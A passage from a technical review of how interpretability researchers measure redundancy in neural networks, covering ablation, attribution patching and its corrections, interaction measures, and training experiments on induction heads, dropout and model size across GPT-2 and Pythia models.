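| Metric | Both heads present | One removed | Both removed | Interaction |
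|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | +0.28 |
| Accuracy, with ties broken at random | 100% | 100% | 50% | +50 points |
| Share of answers with probability above 0.95 | 100% | 0% | 0% | −100 points |

Removing one head halves the logit difference but leaves accuracy unchanged, so the heads look redundant to anyone who measures only accuracy. Each head would be critical to a user who needs answers above 95% confidence. Neither head changes what it contributes when the other is removed, so the unchanged accuracy is not due to one head compensating for the other.

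The log probability of the right answer, which Kramár and colleagues use in their main experiments, is also nonlinear in the logits. The negative log probability rises from 0.02 to 0.13 when one head is removed and to 0.69 when both are, an interaction of +0.46. Kramár and colleagues note that the logit difference avoids this final nonlinearity but depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses for comparison. Checking an apparent redundancy on the logit difference shows whether it comes from the conversion to probabilities or, if the interaction remains, from inside the network.

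### Correcting gradient scores

Patching every component separately is expensive. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron positions on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, or AtP, replaces the separate runs with a straight-line estimate:

estimated change = (corrupt value − clean value) × gradient.

One backward pass gives the gradients for all components. But a gradient measures only the effect of a tiny change around the current value, and it can be almost zero even when removing the component would greatly change the output. Suppose a logistic neuron with no bias receives an input of 10 from a single component. Its output is nearly 1 and its slope is about 0.00005, so the estimated drop in output from removing the component is about 0.0005. The actual drop is about 0.5. The estimate is too low because the curve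 is nearly flat at the starting point, not because the component has a backup.

Kramár and colleagues found that this happens often with the queries and keys that determine attention. Their correction recalculates the attention weights exactly after each query or key changes, then uses the straight-line estimate for the rest of the model. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward runs.

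They also found errors in the gradient-based estimate where a component's direct effect nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers, as happens with self-repair. For example, a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4.9 add up to 0.1. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 2%, the estimated total falls to 0.002, and the component drops far down the ranking.

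Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output each time. It then averages the absolute estimates, with a small adjustment for the pass that blocks the component's own layer. In a 12-layer model where all the cancellation passes through one later layer, blocking that layer gives an estimate of 5. The combined score is about 0.55 without the gradient error and 0.46 with it, so the component is no longer missed. But the score is several times the true total effect and also far from the direct effect. GradDrop is therefore more useful for choosing which components to test than for measuring their importance. Kramár and colleagues found that it helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because the cancellations tended to differ between prompts.

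The combined method, AtP*, is meant to approximate single-component patching. In the OR network, the exact single-ablation effect is 0, so even a perfect approximation would give A a score of 0. To correct this, the method would have to approximate a different quantity.

Edin and colleagues chose joint ablation as the target for their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), published in 2025. GIM changes the backward run in three places:

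- **Attention.** If the heavily weighted tokens carry the same information, the gradient for each attention score is close to zero, because raising one weight lowers the others. GIM recalculates the weights at a higher softmax temperature, which spreads attention more evenly. For scores of 5, 5 and 0, doubling the temperature raises the third token's weight from 0.003 to 0.039. If that token carries different information, the gradients for the first two scores grow several-fold.
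- **Normalisation.** GIM treats the scale factor as a constant, so the gradient leaves out the amplification that other components receive when one shrinks.
- **Products.** When two factors depend on the same input, an ordinary gradient counts the input twice. With an input of 3 and weights of 4 and 5, the factors are 12 and 15 and their product is 180, but the gradient estimate is 360. GIM halves it. This resembles the step from 1 to 0.5 when a Shapley value replaces single ablation in the AND network.

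Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the MIB benchmark, using tasks in models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1 8B. On a measure that combines the performance of circuits of different sizes, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for edge-level attribution patching with integrated gradients, 0.93 for edge-level attribution patching without them, and 0.27 for random selection. On a second measure, which ignores whether a component helps or hurts, GIM was only about level with integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues also acknowledge that joint ablation isn't always the right target. If the change under study would affect only one attention score, the effect of changing that score alone is the correct answer, and GIM will overstate it.

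Some gradient scores make the opposite error and overrate redundant components. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained four-layer transformers to sort or reverse sequences, then ranked their 20 components by the size of the gradient with respect to their weights. This score measures how sensitive the model's error is to a change in the weights, whereas attribution patching uses gradients with respect to activations. The weight-gradient score's correlation with mean-ablation effects was 0.72 for reversal but only 0.27 for sorting.

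In the sorting models, removing one of the overrated components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye's description of this as 14 times the damage predicted from individual results overstates the excess, because it compares the joint loss with the average single loss rather than with the sum of the single losses, which is the additive prediction. Accuracy also required the whole sequence to be right, and that metric can create an interaction by itself. Ye's data show that a large weight gradient can coexist with a small single-ablation effect, but they don't establish that the components take over from each other.

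### Interactions hidden in patching scores

To see how much these differences matter in trained language models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the effect of noising each attention head with the effect of restoring it alone. In GPT-2 small, one of the name-mover heads for IOI shows an OR-like pattern. Restoring it raises the logit difference by 2.58, the largest effect of any head, but noising it lowers the difference by only 0.29, the twelfth largest.

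The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads behave more like inputs to an AND gate. All nine rank in the top 26 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues remove them, but only one does when the heads are restored one at a time. These heads detect and pass on the repeated name, and restoring one has little effect while the heads that use its signal are still corrupted. Each test, used alone, would therefore misrank a different part of the circuit.

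How much the two rankings disagree also depends on the corrupt prompt. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the correlation between the rankings was 0.92 when the corrupt prompt swapped the two names but 0.51 when it used three different names. In GPT-2 medium, the three-name version gave 0.15. The interaction that causes the gap depends on how much the head and its bypass change, and similar prompts change both only a little. Close agreement between the rankings may therefore reflect similar prompts more than a lack of redundancy.

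A gap between the effects of removing and restoring a component doesn't show which components are responsible for it. Four of the backup name-movers have the OR-like gap, but three of them showed little sign of covering for the name-movers, since their interaction with that group was at most 0.02 in size. Another backup head had only a small gap, but its single-ablation effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name-movers were removed. The sign of a gap can also have more than one explanation, because the two negative name-movers, which reduce support for the right answer, had a gap in the same direction as the AND-like heads.

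Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that one signed number per pair cannot describe such cases. They replace it with three numbers for each component, based on how much the component improves the output when different sets of others are present:

- unique = its smallest gain in any context;
- redundant = its gain when it is the only component present, minus its smallest gain;
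- synergistic = its largest gain in any context, minus its gain when it is the only component present.

When gains are measured directly on the output, A's profile is (0, 1, 0) in the OR network, (0.5, 0, 0) in the ADDER and (0, 0, 1) in the AND. Unlike a Shapley value, the profile distinguishes the three networks. Aghilar and colleagues instead calculate gains as reductions in a loss, which can change the profile. With squared error, the ADDER profile becomes (0.25, 0.5, 0), because the first component added removes most of the error.

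For two components, the ordinary interaction already distinguishes the networks, so the argument for a richer score depends on larger groups. Aghilar and colleagues demonstrate the need for one with an output that is 1 when an odd number of three binary inputs are 1. If any input is random, the output is 1 half the time, whatever the other two are. One family of pairwise scores gives every pair 0 and misses the joint effect. Another gives each pair +0.25 or −0.25, which looks like a pair effect but comes from all three inputs. The three-part profile gives each input (0, 0, 0.5). The researchers state that the pairwise scores' failure is exact in this minimal case and is not a universal impossibility result.

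Their component profile does not distinguish the network that needs any two of three components from the AND network. No component achieves anything alone in either network, so each has the profile (0, 0, 1), although only the two-of-three network survives any single ablation. Aghilar and colleagues also define pair scores that record the strongest redundancy and strongest synergy in any context. Both scores are 1 in the two-of-three network, which correctly shows that two components can depend on each other in one context and substitute for each other in another.

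### The cost in model runs

More informative measures generally need more runs. The table gives the approximate number of runs for one prompt, or one pair of clean and corrupt prompts, in a network with n components and L layers.

| Measure | Question it answers | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | How much does this component write straight to the output? | One forward run for all components |
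| Single ablation | What is lost if only this component fails? | One forward run per component, plus the intact run |
| Restoring alone | Is this component enough when the rest is corrupt? | One forward run per component, plus the clean and corrupt runs |
| Attribution patching | What would a small change do, scaled up to a full patch? | Two forward and one backward for all components |
| GradDrop | Might cancellation have hidden this component? | L backward runs on top of attribution patching |
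| GIM | What would happen if interacting attention scores changed together? | Two forward and one modified backward for all components |
| Integrated gradients | What is this component's share when all components change together? | One forward and one backward per step along the path |
| Shapley value | What is this component's average effect over all removal orders? | 2ⁿ forward runs for an exact answer, fewer with sampling |
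| Pair interactions | Which pairs cover for or depend on each other? | n(n + 1)/2 ablated forward runs, plus the intact run |
| CoAx | Which components matter more once a chosen set is gone? | Two forward runs per candidate, plus two shared runs |
| Three-part profile | How does this component's role vary with context? | 2ⁿ combinations, each averaged over several replacement values |

For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, single ablation takes 145 forward runs, testing all pairs takes 10,441, and testing every combination would take more than 10⁴³. Aghilar and colleagues could calculate exact profiles for IOI because they limited the analysis to ten components, which have 1,024 combinations. When they sample combinations instead, they may miss the one in which a component is least useful, and so overestimate its unique contribution.

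CoAx needs 284 runs if the three name-movers are the primary set and the other 141 heads are candidates. Gong and colleagues report that, on a single graphics processor, scoring with 48 prompts took 5.7 seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama-3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads. CoAx is this fast only when the primary set to remove is already known.

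## Experiments on small networks

The measures described so far apply to networks that are already trained. Researchers who train their own networks can also vary one training choice while keeping the task and final accuracy nearly fixed, then check whether tolerance to damage changes. These experiments can show that redundancy differs between networks that behave alike, and sometimes why, but not how common such differences are among large language models, which learn many tasks at once from text that nobody designed for training.

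### Eight induction heads where one would do

The most complete experiment of this kind is about induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers. Each input consists of a handwritten character, its label, a second character, its label, and then one of the two characters again, whose label the network must give. They drew the two labels at random from a set of five for every sequence, so the network had to look up the answer in the sequence instead of learning a fixed label for each character. With 50 characters they had 78,400 training sequences, and a training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

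At first the network guessed between the two labels in the sequence, which gives an accuracy of 50%. Then its error dropped suddenly as induction heads formed, and its accuracy rose to 99.99%. It also performed well on characters and pairs of labels it had not seen in training. All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree, attending more to the right label than to the wrong one. Head 3 formed first and became the strongest.

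Singh and colleagues then switched off second-layer heads in two ways, first removing one at a time and then keeping only one at a time:

| Second-layer heads left on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
| All except one of the weaker heads | Almost unchanged |
| All except Head 3 | About 98% |
| Only Head 3 | About 98% |

The seven heads other than Head 3 together match its performance, and some of them perform well alone, but removing any one of them has almost no effect. The more a head attended to the right label, the better it performed as the only head. Singh and colleagues therefore warn that removing single components can lead researchers to dismiss parts of a network that carry out the function.

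Removing Head 3 lowers accuracy by about 2 points, and so does removing the other seven heads together. Removing all eight would leave accuracy no better than chance between two labels, a loss of about 50 points. The interaction between Head 3 and the other seven is therefore roughly +46 points, close to the OR network's pattern.

All eight heads are active all the time, as when Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle together. They work in parallel in the second layer, which is the last, so removing one can't change the others' outputs. The redundancy therefore doesn't come from a backup switching on. Singh and colleagues call the heads additive. This is compatible with the estimate above because accuracy flattens near 100%, which can make additive heads look redundant.

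The extra heads did speed up training. Singh and colleagues retrained the network eight times from the same starting weights, each time with a different second-layer head on and the other seven off throughout. Every version reached the same near-perfect accuracy on the training sequences, but the sudden drop in error came later than in the full network. Head 3 learned fastest alone, which may be why it became the strongest when all eight trained together. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network but among the slowest on its own, so the other heads probably helped it.

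These single-head networks solve the same task as the full network with about the same accuracy, using the same kind of head. But each has only one induction head, so its implementation is critical-path by construction, while the full network's is redundant.

The first layer was redundant too. It had three previous-token heads, which copy each token's predecessor into that token's residual stream, and induction heads depend on this copying. Any one of the three was enough for at least one of the strongest induction heads to perform above chance. The two groups were therefore connected many-to-many, with no separate chain for each induction head.

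### Networks that memorise their data

Earlier experiments with image classifiers showed that networks with similar training accuracy can differ in their tolerance to damage. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained with varying shares of their labels shuffled. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising them. The image sets were handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and the much larger ImageNet. The networks reached nearly 100% training accuracy whatever the share of shuffled labels.

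Morcos and colleagues then set more and more units to zero, in random order, and measured accuracy on the training images. Networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true labels, although a larger share of shuffled labels didn't always lead to an earlier loss. They reasoned that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen unit is more likely to matter.

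Networks with equal training accuracy can still behave differently, since one that has memorised shuffled labels fails on new images. Morcos and colleagues therefore also trained 200 networks of the same design on the true CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the data and the learning rate. The five networks that were most accurate on new images tolerated the removal of units better than the five that were least accurate. Shuffled labels can't explain this difference, but the fragile networks were again less accurate on new images.

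*Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk, 2018) confirmed the pattern in networks that all fitted their training data perfectly. Randomly removing units distinguished the memorising networks, but less sharply than a test that compressed each layer's activity into a few non-negative patterns. In 96 other networks trained without shuffled labels, both measures correlated with error on new images, and the compression test again did better.

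A second follow-up showed that a network can seem redundant when judged by overall accuracy while depending heavily on one unit for a small part of its task. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 points on bedrooms and 23 points on youth hostels. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

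### Equal accuracy on new data, unequal tolerance

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) is a closer match than the memorisation experiments. It studies grokking, the sudden improvement on new data that some networks show long after they have fitted their training data. The paper compares networks with the same algorithm and the same accuracy on new data, 0.998, but different learning rules. The equalization rule spreads the computation over many neurons, while the reference rule concentrates it in fewer. When the researchers pruned networks of 2,048 neurons until accuracy fell to 0.95, as few as 33 to 98 neurons remained under the reference rule, compared with 138 to 229 under equalization.

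The distributed networks withstood more damage when the researchers deleted neurons at random, started with those that had the largest outgoing weights, or chose the most damaging neuron at each step. But the concentrated networks had many nearly unused neurons that could be deleted without reducing accuracy. When the researchers deleted the least-used neurons first, accuracy stayed above 0.9 until 62% of the neurons were gone in the concentrated networks, compared with 20% in the distributed networks.

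Spreading a computation can protect it even when, as in an ADDER with many members, no neuron compensates for another. Suppose n neurons each contribute 1/n to an output, and a researcher deletes each one with probability p. The output then averages 1 − p, and its standard deviation relative to that average is

√(p / ((1 − p)n)).

Suppose a group's output is the sum of equal contributions from its neurons, and each neuron is deleted independently with probability p = 0.2. The standard deviation of the output is then 10% of its mean for 25 neurons and 2.5% for 400. The larger group's output is steadier even though its neurons don't interact, so a slow decline under random deletion doesn't by itself show that components compensate for each other.

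*Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026) compares CH3L3 and RLR, two methods of training networks with few connections. Both reached practically the same accuracy on all four datasets, but which was more robust also depended on the order in which connections were removed. CH3L3 networks tolerated random removal better on three datasets and about equally well on the fourth. RLR networks did better on all four when the weakest connections were removed first, so it would be misleading to call either method simply the more redundant one.

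The random seed, which sets the starting weights, may alone change the result of an ablation. Ye reports separate figures for ten small transformers trained to sort sequences. Three of them had a baseline accuracy of 72%. In each of the three, removing a single one of the components that the gradient score overrated changed accuracy by less than three points on average. Removing those components together lowered accuracy by 10 points in one network, 26 in another and all 72 in the third. But Ye chose the components and the length of the test sequences separately for each network, so the seed may not account for the whole difference.

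Neuroscientists had similarly found that neural circuits in crabs and lobsters can work equally well but differ in how much disturbance they tolerate. *Neural circuit function redundancy in brain disorders* (Mizusaki and O'Donnell, 2021) reviews work by Eve Marder and colleagues on the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that produces rhythmic activity. In computer models, very different strengths of ion channels and synapses produced the same rhythm, with the neurons active in the same order. In animals, cellular properties varied two- to threefold between individuals whose circuits worked consistently. Yet individual animals can differ in their sensitivity to temperature, acidity and the chemicals that modulate neurons. Mizusaki and O'Donnell illustrate the reason with a map of circuit performance against two parameters. Two circuits can perform equally well at different points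 on the map, but the same shift in one parameter can leave one unharmed and make the other fail. These perturbations change the strength of components instead of removing them, so they resemble ablation only loosely.

### Dropout of units, heads and layers

Dropout is a plausible cause of redundancy. It switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so a network that relies on any one unit will often fail during training. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout was responsible for the backup name-movers in GPT-2 small, but they didn't test the idea. Singh and colleagues' network developed redundant heads without dropout, so redundancy doesn't require dropout, though dropout could still increase it.

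Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and found that dropout's protection against ablation can have a sharp limit. The networks lost little training accuracy until the share of removed units reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels deteriorated quickly, while those trained on true labels remained about equally robust at every dropout rate. They proposed that a memorising network makes just enough copies of its information to survive training. This would explain the results, but they didn't identify the copies. They also found that batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity using its statistics over a batch of examples, made CIFAR-10 networks substantially more tolerant of ablation, without any such threshold.

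Dropout can also shift a network's dependence on single units from one layer to another. Zhou and colleagues trained a scene classifier with half the units in its last convolutional layer switched off at each training step. Removing any one unit from that layer then did much less damage to the worst-affected class than it did without dropout, because information about each class was spread over more units. But single units in the layer before it became more important for particular classes, and overall accuracy was 2% lower.

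Other researchers have dropped whole attention heads during training. *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) describes removing each head with a fixed probability at every training step and rescaling the remaining output, so the model has to perform the task with a different random subset of heads each time. *Stochastic Attention Head Removal* (2020) reports that, under a similar method for speech recognition, heads that were redundant in the ordinary model learned useful patterns. Head dropout may therefore lead redundant heads to learn new functions, as well as encouraging copies of existing ones.

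The clearest evidence comes from dropping whole layers during training. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) showed that this makes models more robust to losing layers afterward. In *Don't Drop Dropout*, Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) tested the method on language models with billions of parameters. These are far larger than most other networks in this section, but the comparison is just as controlled. In the table, the two models in each pair have the same architecture and training data. Lower loss means better prediction.

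| Parameters | Highest dropout rate | Loss with all layers | Loss with every other layer skipped | Loss when stopping three quarters of the way through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | None | 1.849 | 4.260 | 3.943 |
| 1.8 billion | 0.6 | 1.836 | 2.282 | 2.329 |
| 3.9 billion | None | 1.732 | 6.446 | 3.834 |
| 3.9 billion | 0.8 | 1.745 | 2.129 | 2.143 |

When intact, the 3.9-billion-parameter models trained with and without layer dropout differ in loss by only 0.013. Skipping every other layer raises the loss by 4.71 in the model trained without dropout and by 0.38 in the model trained with it. The dropout rate was highest in the last layer and fell to zero by the end of training, so the tolerance for skipped layers lasted after dropout had stopped.

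Training with layer dropout clearly caused this tolerance, but the mechanism is less certain. Later layers may take over the work of missing ones, or each layer may do less that the others depend on. The tolerance also depends on which layers are dropped in training. In smaller models, dropping only alternate layers protected best against skipping scattered layers, but it didn't help when the model stopped at an early layer. Elhoushi and colleagues leave open whether dropping heads or neurons would give a similar tolerance.

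Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) suggest in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that dropout makes language models store multiple independent copies of each fact. They trained versions of BERT and Pythia with and without unit dropout, then tried to change facts stored in the BERT models. MEND, an editing method that alters a model's weights, succeeded more often in models trained without dropout. ReFT, which alters internal activity, worked about equally well in both. The extra copies would explain why MEND had more trouble with dropout-trained models. But Liu and colleagues didn't ablate the supposed copies, and the models without dropout also performed better, so the comparison didn't hold behaviour constant.

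### Network size

Wider networks have room for copies, and some form them. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) examines the last hidden layer of image classifiers. When this layer is wide enough, a large enough random group of its neurons can fit the training data perfectly without the others. The researchers call such groups clones because a linear map can convert the activity of any group into that of another, up to some random error. The prediction error falls with the inverse square root of the group's size, as it does when averaging independent noisy estimates, so a group four times as large has half the error.

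*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes the test in more detail. The researchers drew 500 random groups of each size from layers of 512 or 1,024 neurons and set all the other neurons to zero. Above a certain size, a group from the wide network performed about as well as a complete network of the group's width. Clones appeared in wide networks only when the network fitted its training data with zero error and the researchers used weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

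Two recent experiments with damage other than ablation found opposite effects of size. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that networks built from larger modules kept more of their accuracy after disturbances to their weights, which fits the idea that larger modules are more redundant. At module sizes below 60, an indirect training method, in which a second network generates the weights, also produced more robust modules. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) found that wider networks failed sooner when random bits in their stored weights flipped. On handwritten digits, with a flip probability of 0.00001, a network with 1,024 units per hidden layer lost nearly 40% of its accuracy, while one with 64 units per layer remained robust.

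The results disagree partly because the experiments damaged the networks in different ways. A connection matrix between two layers of 1,024 units has 256 times as many weights as one between two layers of 64, so the same bit-flip probability causes far more faults. A flipped bit can also add a large wrong signal, whereas an ablation only removes a signal. The bit-flip result suggests that size doesn't protect a network against every kind of damage, but it doesn't contradict the experiments in which researchers removed neurons.

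### Length of training

The effect of longer training on redundancy varies between networks. In one of Morcos and colleagues' digit classifiers, tolerance to unit removal began to fall when the network started to overfit, meaning that its error kept falling on the training data but not on new data. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found the opposite trend in GPT-2 by following one name-mover head while the model was trained further on IOI sentences. Self-repair after the head's removal grew roughly in proportion to training time, until its behaviour changed abruptly. The researchers hypothesise that dropout and a growing number of backup heads are responsible, but leave this for further work.

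Training time can also undermine a comparison between equally accurate networks. *ConwayNet* (2026) compares an ordinary network with one that has lateral inhibition, in which active units suppress their neighbours. It trained one network of each kind on four image datasets for 500 epochs, or passes through the data, and measured how much accuracy each lost under noise. The ordinary network became more robust with training, while the inhibited one became less robust. On a set of clothing images, the inhibited network's accuracy loss under noise grew from 3.2 points at epoch 10 to 9.4 at epoch 500. On three of the four datasets, the inhibited network was more robust early in training, but the ordinary network was more robust by the end.

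The inhibited network takes longer than the ordinary one to reach a given accuracy. Matching them on accuracy therefore compares an ordinary network early in training with an inhibited one late in training, while matching them on training time compares both late in training. *ConwayNet* tests noise rather than ablation, but the same problem can arise in any experiment that matches networks on accuracy and then compares their tolerance to damage.

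## Comparisons between language models that share a circuit

Comparing today's public language models shows how much their responses to similar ablations vary, but it can't isolate causes as well as experiments on small networks can, because nobody trained the models as matched pairs. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that induction heads help models use earlier text to predict later text, but they had ablation results only for small models. In August 2026, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reported that ablating the five strongest induction heads in each of six models removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of a model's copying gain. The loss was smallest in the two larger GPT-2 models.

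### Five heads in six models

Each test prompt contains 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model can't predict the first block, but it can predict the second by copying. The copying gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In GPT-2 small, the loss falls from 12.61 nats to 0.21, so the gain is 12.40.

The study picked the five heads in each model with the strongest induction attention pattern, then mean-ablated all five together.

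| Model | Attention heads | Share removed | Second-block loss, intact | Second-block loss, five heads ablated | Copying gain destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 3.5% | 0.21 | 7.65 | 60.8% |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 1.3% | 0.20 | 0.62 | 4.7% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 0.7% | 0.24 | 0.59 | 3.6% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 144 | 3.5% | 0.42 | 9.11 | 63.7% |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 3.5% | 7.33 | 17.34 | 60.0% |
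| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 0.5% | 0.41 | 5.43 | 41.3% |

The three GPT-2 models copy almost equally well when intact, but after ablation GPT-2 small loses most of this ability, while the other two keep nearly all of it. The percentages understate the damage to the larger models. The geometric mean probability of the right token falls from 0.82 to 0.54 in GPT-2 medium, compared with a fall from 0.81 to 0.0005 in GPT-2 small.

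The damage to GPT-2 small is specific to these heads. Ablating five random heads from the same layers removed a median of 0.5% of the model's gain across five draws, and at most 1.4%. For the other models, each random set had as many heads as a larger group that the study also ablated, so these sets are only a rough check on the five-head result.

Even this rough check casts doubt on the GPT-Neo result. Ablating random sets of 32 heads destroyed 97.1% of the gain when the heads came from the same layers as the larger group, and 63.5% when they came from outside that group. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* links this fragility to the model's residual stream, where a single dimension carries 43% of the variance, and treats GPT-Neo as a caveat rather than evidence. Without GPT-Neo, the range is 3.6% to 60.8%, so the contrast between models doesn't depend on it.

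A few random draws may also give a poor baseline. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeated its random-head ablations with eight more draws in each of two models. In OLMo 1B, all the results fell within about one percentage point of each other. In Pythia 1B, the original draw gave 36% on the paper's induction test, while the eight new ones averaged 8%.

The study removed the five heads together, not one at a time, so its result doesn't show that GPT-2 small is critical-path in the strict sense. In GPT-2 medium, copying survives the loss of all five heads, so they don't form a complete redundant set there. Either other heads compensate for the loss, or the five did little of the copying to begin with. The latter is possible because the selection score measures where a head attends, not what it writes. Ablating these five heads along with 42 others removes 93.4% of GPT-2 medium's gain, so the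 behaviour does depend on attention heads, but this figure alone doesn't show how much each one contributes.

### Skill, size and the share of heads removed

Differences in skill, as measured by copying loss, can't explain the contrast within the GPT-2 family, but they complicate the comparison with Pythia 160M, whose loss on the repeated block is 7.33 nats even when intact. Models with equal losses can also have different margins, and a model with a larger margin can lose more of its signal before the damage shows.

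A more obvious problem is that five heads are 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% of those in GPT-2 large. If the damage were proportional to this share, the 60.8% loss in GPT-2 small would imply losses of 23% in GPT-2 medium and 12% in GPT-2 large, but the measured losses are 4.7% and 3.6%. The 60.0% loss in Pythia 160M would imply an 8% loss in Pythia 2.8B, about a fifth of the measured 41.3%. Removing a fixed number of heads therefore distorts the comparison, but correcting for the share doesn't remove the differences between models.

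Size doesn't explain these differences either. Pythia 2.8B has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-2 large, yet it loses over eleven times as much of its copying gain. The two families also differ in their training text, in how they represent position, and in whether a layer's MLP receives the output of that layer's attention heads. Any of these could matter, and six models are too few to separate their effects.

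Other researchers remove a fixed share of heads instead of a fixed number. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) ablated the top 1% and 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B and, for comparison, equal shares of random heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) measured accuracy as the number of ablated heads increased. The resulting curve for each model is more informative than a single point, because two models can lose equally little accuracy when five heads are ablated and then diverge at twenty.

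GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M can be compared at equal counts and equal shares because each has 36,864 MLP neurons. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* ranked these neurons by how strongly their output weights align with the input weights of the five induction heads. Ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5% of the copying gain in GPT-2 small and 37.1% in Pythia 160M, compared with 0.1% and 5.1% for random neurons. But loss on ordinary text rose by 0.11 nats in GPT-2 small and 1.42 in Pythia 160M, so part of Pythia's larger drop in copying gain may come from general damage.

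A model with redundant heads can still be fragile elsewhere. The same study removed two directions from the residual stream at every layer, chosen because they carry position more than token identity. This destroyed 82.5% of the gain in GPT-2 medium and 81.8% in GPT-2 large, the two models that barely depended on their five strongest induction heads. Removing random pairs of directions destroyed about 1% or less. Removing the chosen directions also raised loss on ordinary text, by 3.4 and 1.3 nats, so it didn't affect only copying. Still, the result suggests that heads that can replace one another may all depend on the same positional signal.

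### A small and a larger Pythia model

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, compared two models from one family, which share their training text and basic design. Pythia 14M has 24 attention heads and Pythia 410M has 384. The task was to separate the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how far apart each model places the two uses internally, then calculated how much of the variation in human relatedness ratings this distance explains (R²). After training, Pythia 14M scored 0.15 and Pythia 410M scored 0.52.

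They then looked for heads that attend from "lamb" to the word that determines its meaning, and set those heads' query and key weights to zero. The heads still write to the residual stream, but their attention no longer depends on the content of the tokens. Other heads from the same layers served as controls. Averaged over checkpoints throughout training, disabling the target heads lowered R² by about 0.03 more than disabling controls did in the 14M model, and by about 0.001 more in the 410M model. In the layer where the 410M model performs best, disabling the target heads had no more effect than disabling the controls.

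The gap is still about 30-fold when the losses are expressed as fractions of each intact model's R² (about 0.21 and 0.007), so it isn't just a result of the larger model's higher score. The number of heads probably explains much of it. If every head contributed equally and none compensated for another, a single head would matter 16 times less in a model with 16 times as many. Some of the 14M ablations removed two heads at once, which may account for part of the remaining factor of about two. The ratio rose to about 50 when Rivière and Trott instead reset the weights to their values after one training step. They suggest that heads in the larger model may overlap in function, but these results are also compatible with a large ADDER.

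The 14M and 410M models don't clearly share a circuit either. When Rivière and Trott separated the two words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one of the 14M model's two target heads attended to "of" instead. It had mostly been attending to the previous token. Several heads in the 410M model still attended to "friendly", and some also worked when the clue was a verb. The larger model's heads therefore perform a more general function, so the comparison mixes differences in redundancy and mechanism.

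### The same architecture, trained again

Training one architecture repeatedly from different random seeds holds size, head count and data fixed. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, did this for 26 configurations, with 50 runs of each model of two, four or eight layers and five runs of each 12-layer model. They define the stability of a head h as

stability(h) = average over the other runs of [the highest similarity between h and any head in the same layer of that run].

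The similarity score compares the two heads' attention patterns on 100 prompts and is 1 when the patterns are identical. The best match is needed because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

In an eight-layer model, average stability, or how closely heads agree across separate training runs, was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, where the least stable layer was around the middle. Bali and colleagues also compared the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which adds weight decay. Heads were clearly more stable with AdamW in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLP layers, while performance on new text hardly changed.

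The stability of heads across runs doesn't tell us whether tolerance to ablation also varies. Bali and colleagues ablated heads in only one run of each configuration. They found that unstable heads tended to matter more in later layers, although the correlations were small and noisy. Low stability could accompany redundancy, since a job that many heads can do may go to different heads in different runs. It could equally mean that each run has its own critical-path head, and attention patterns can't distinguish the two cases.

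Rivière and Trott found similar variation in nine runs of Pythia 14M. The head that attended most to the disambiguating word was in the third layer in about half the runs and in the fourth layer in the rest, but the ability emerged at about the same point in training. They didn't repeat the ablations on these runs.

### When two models have the same circuit

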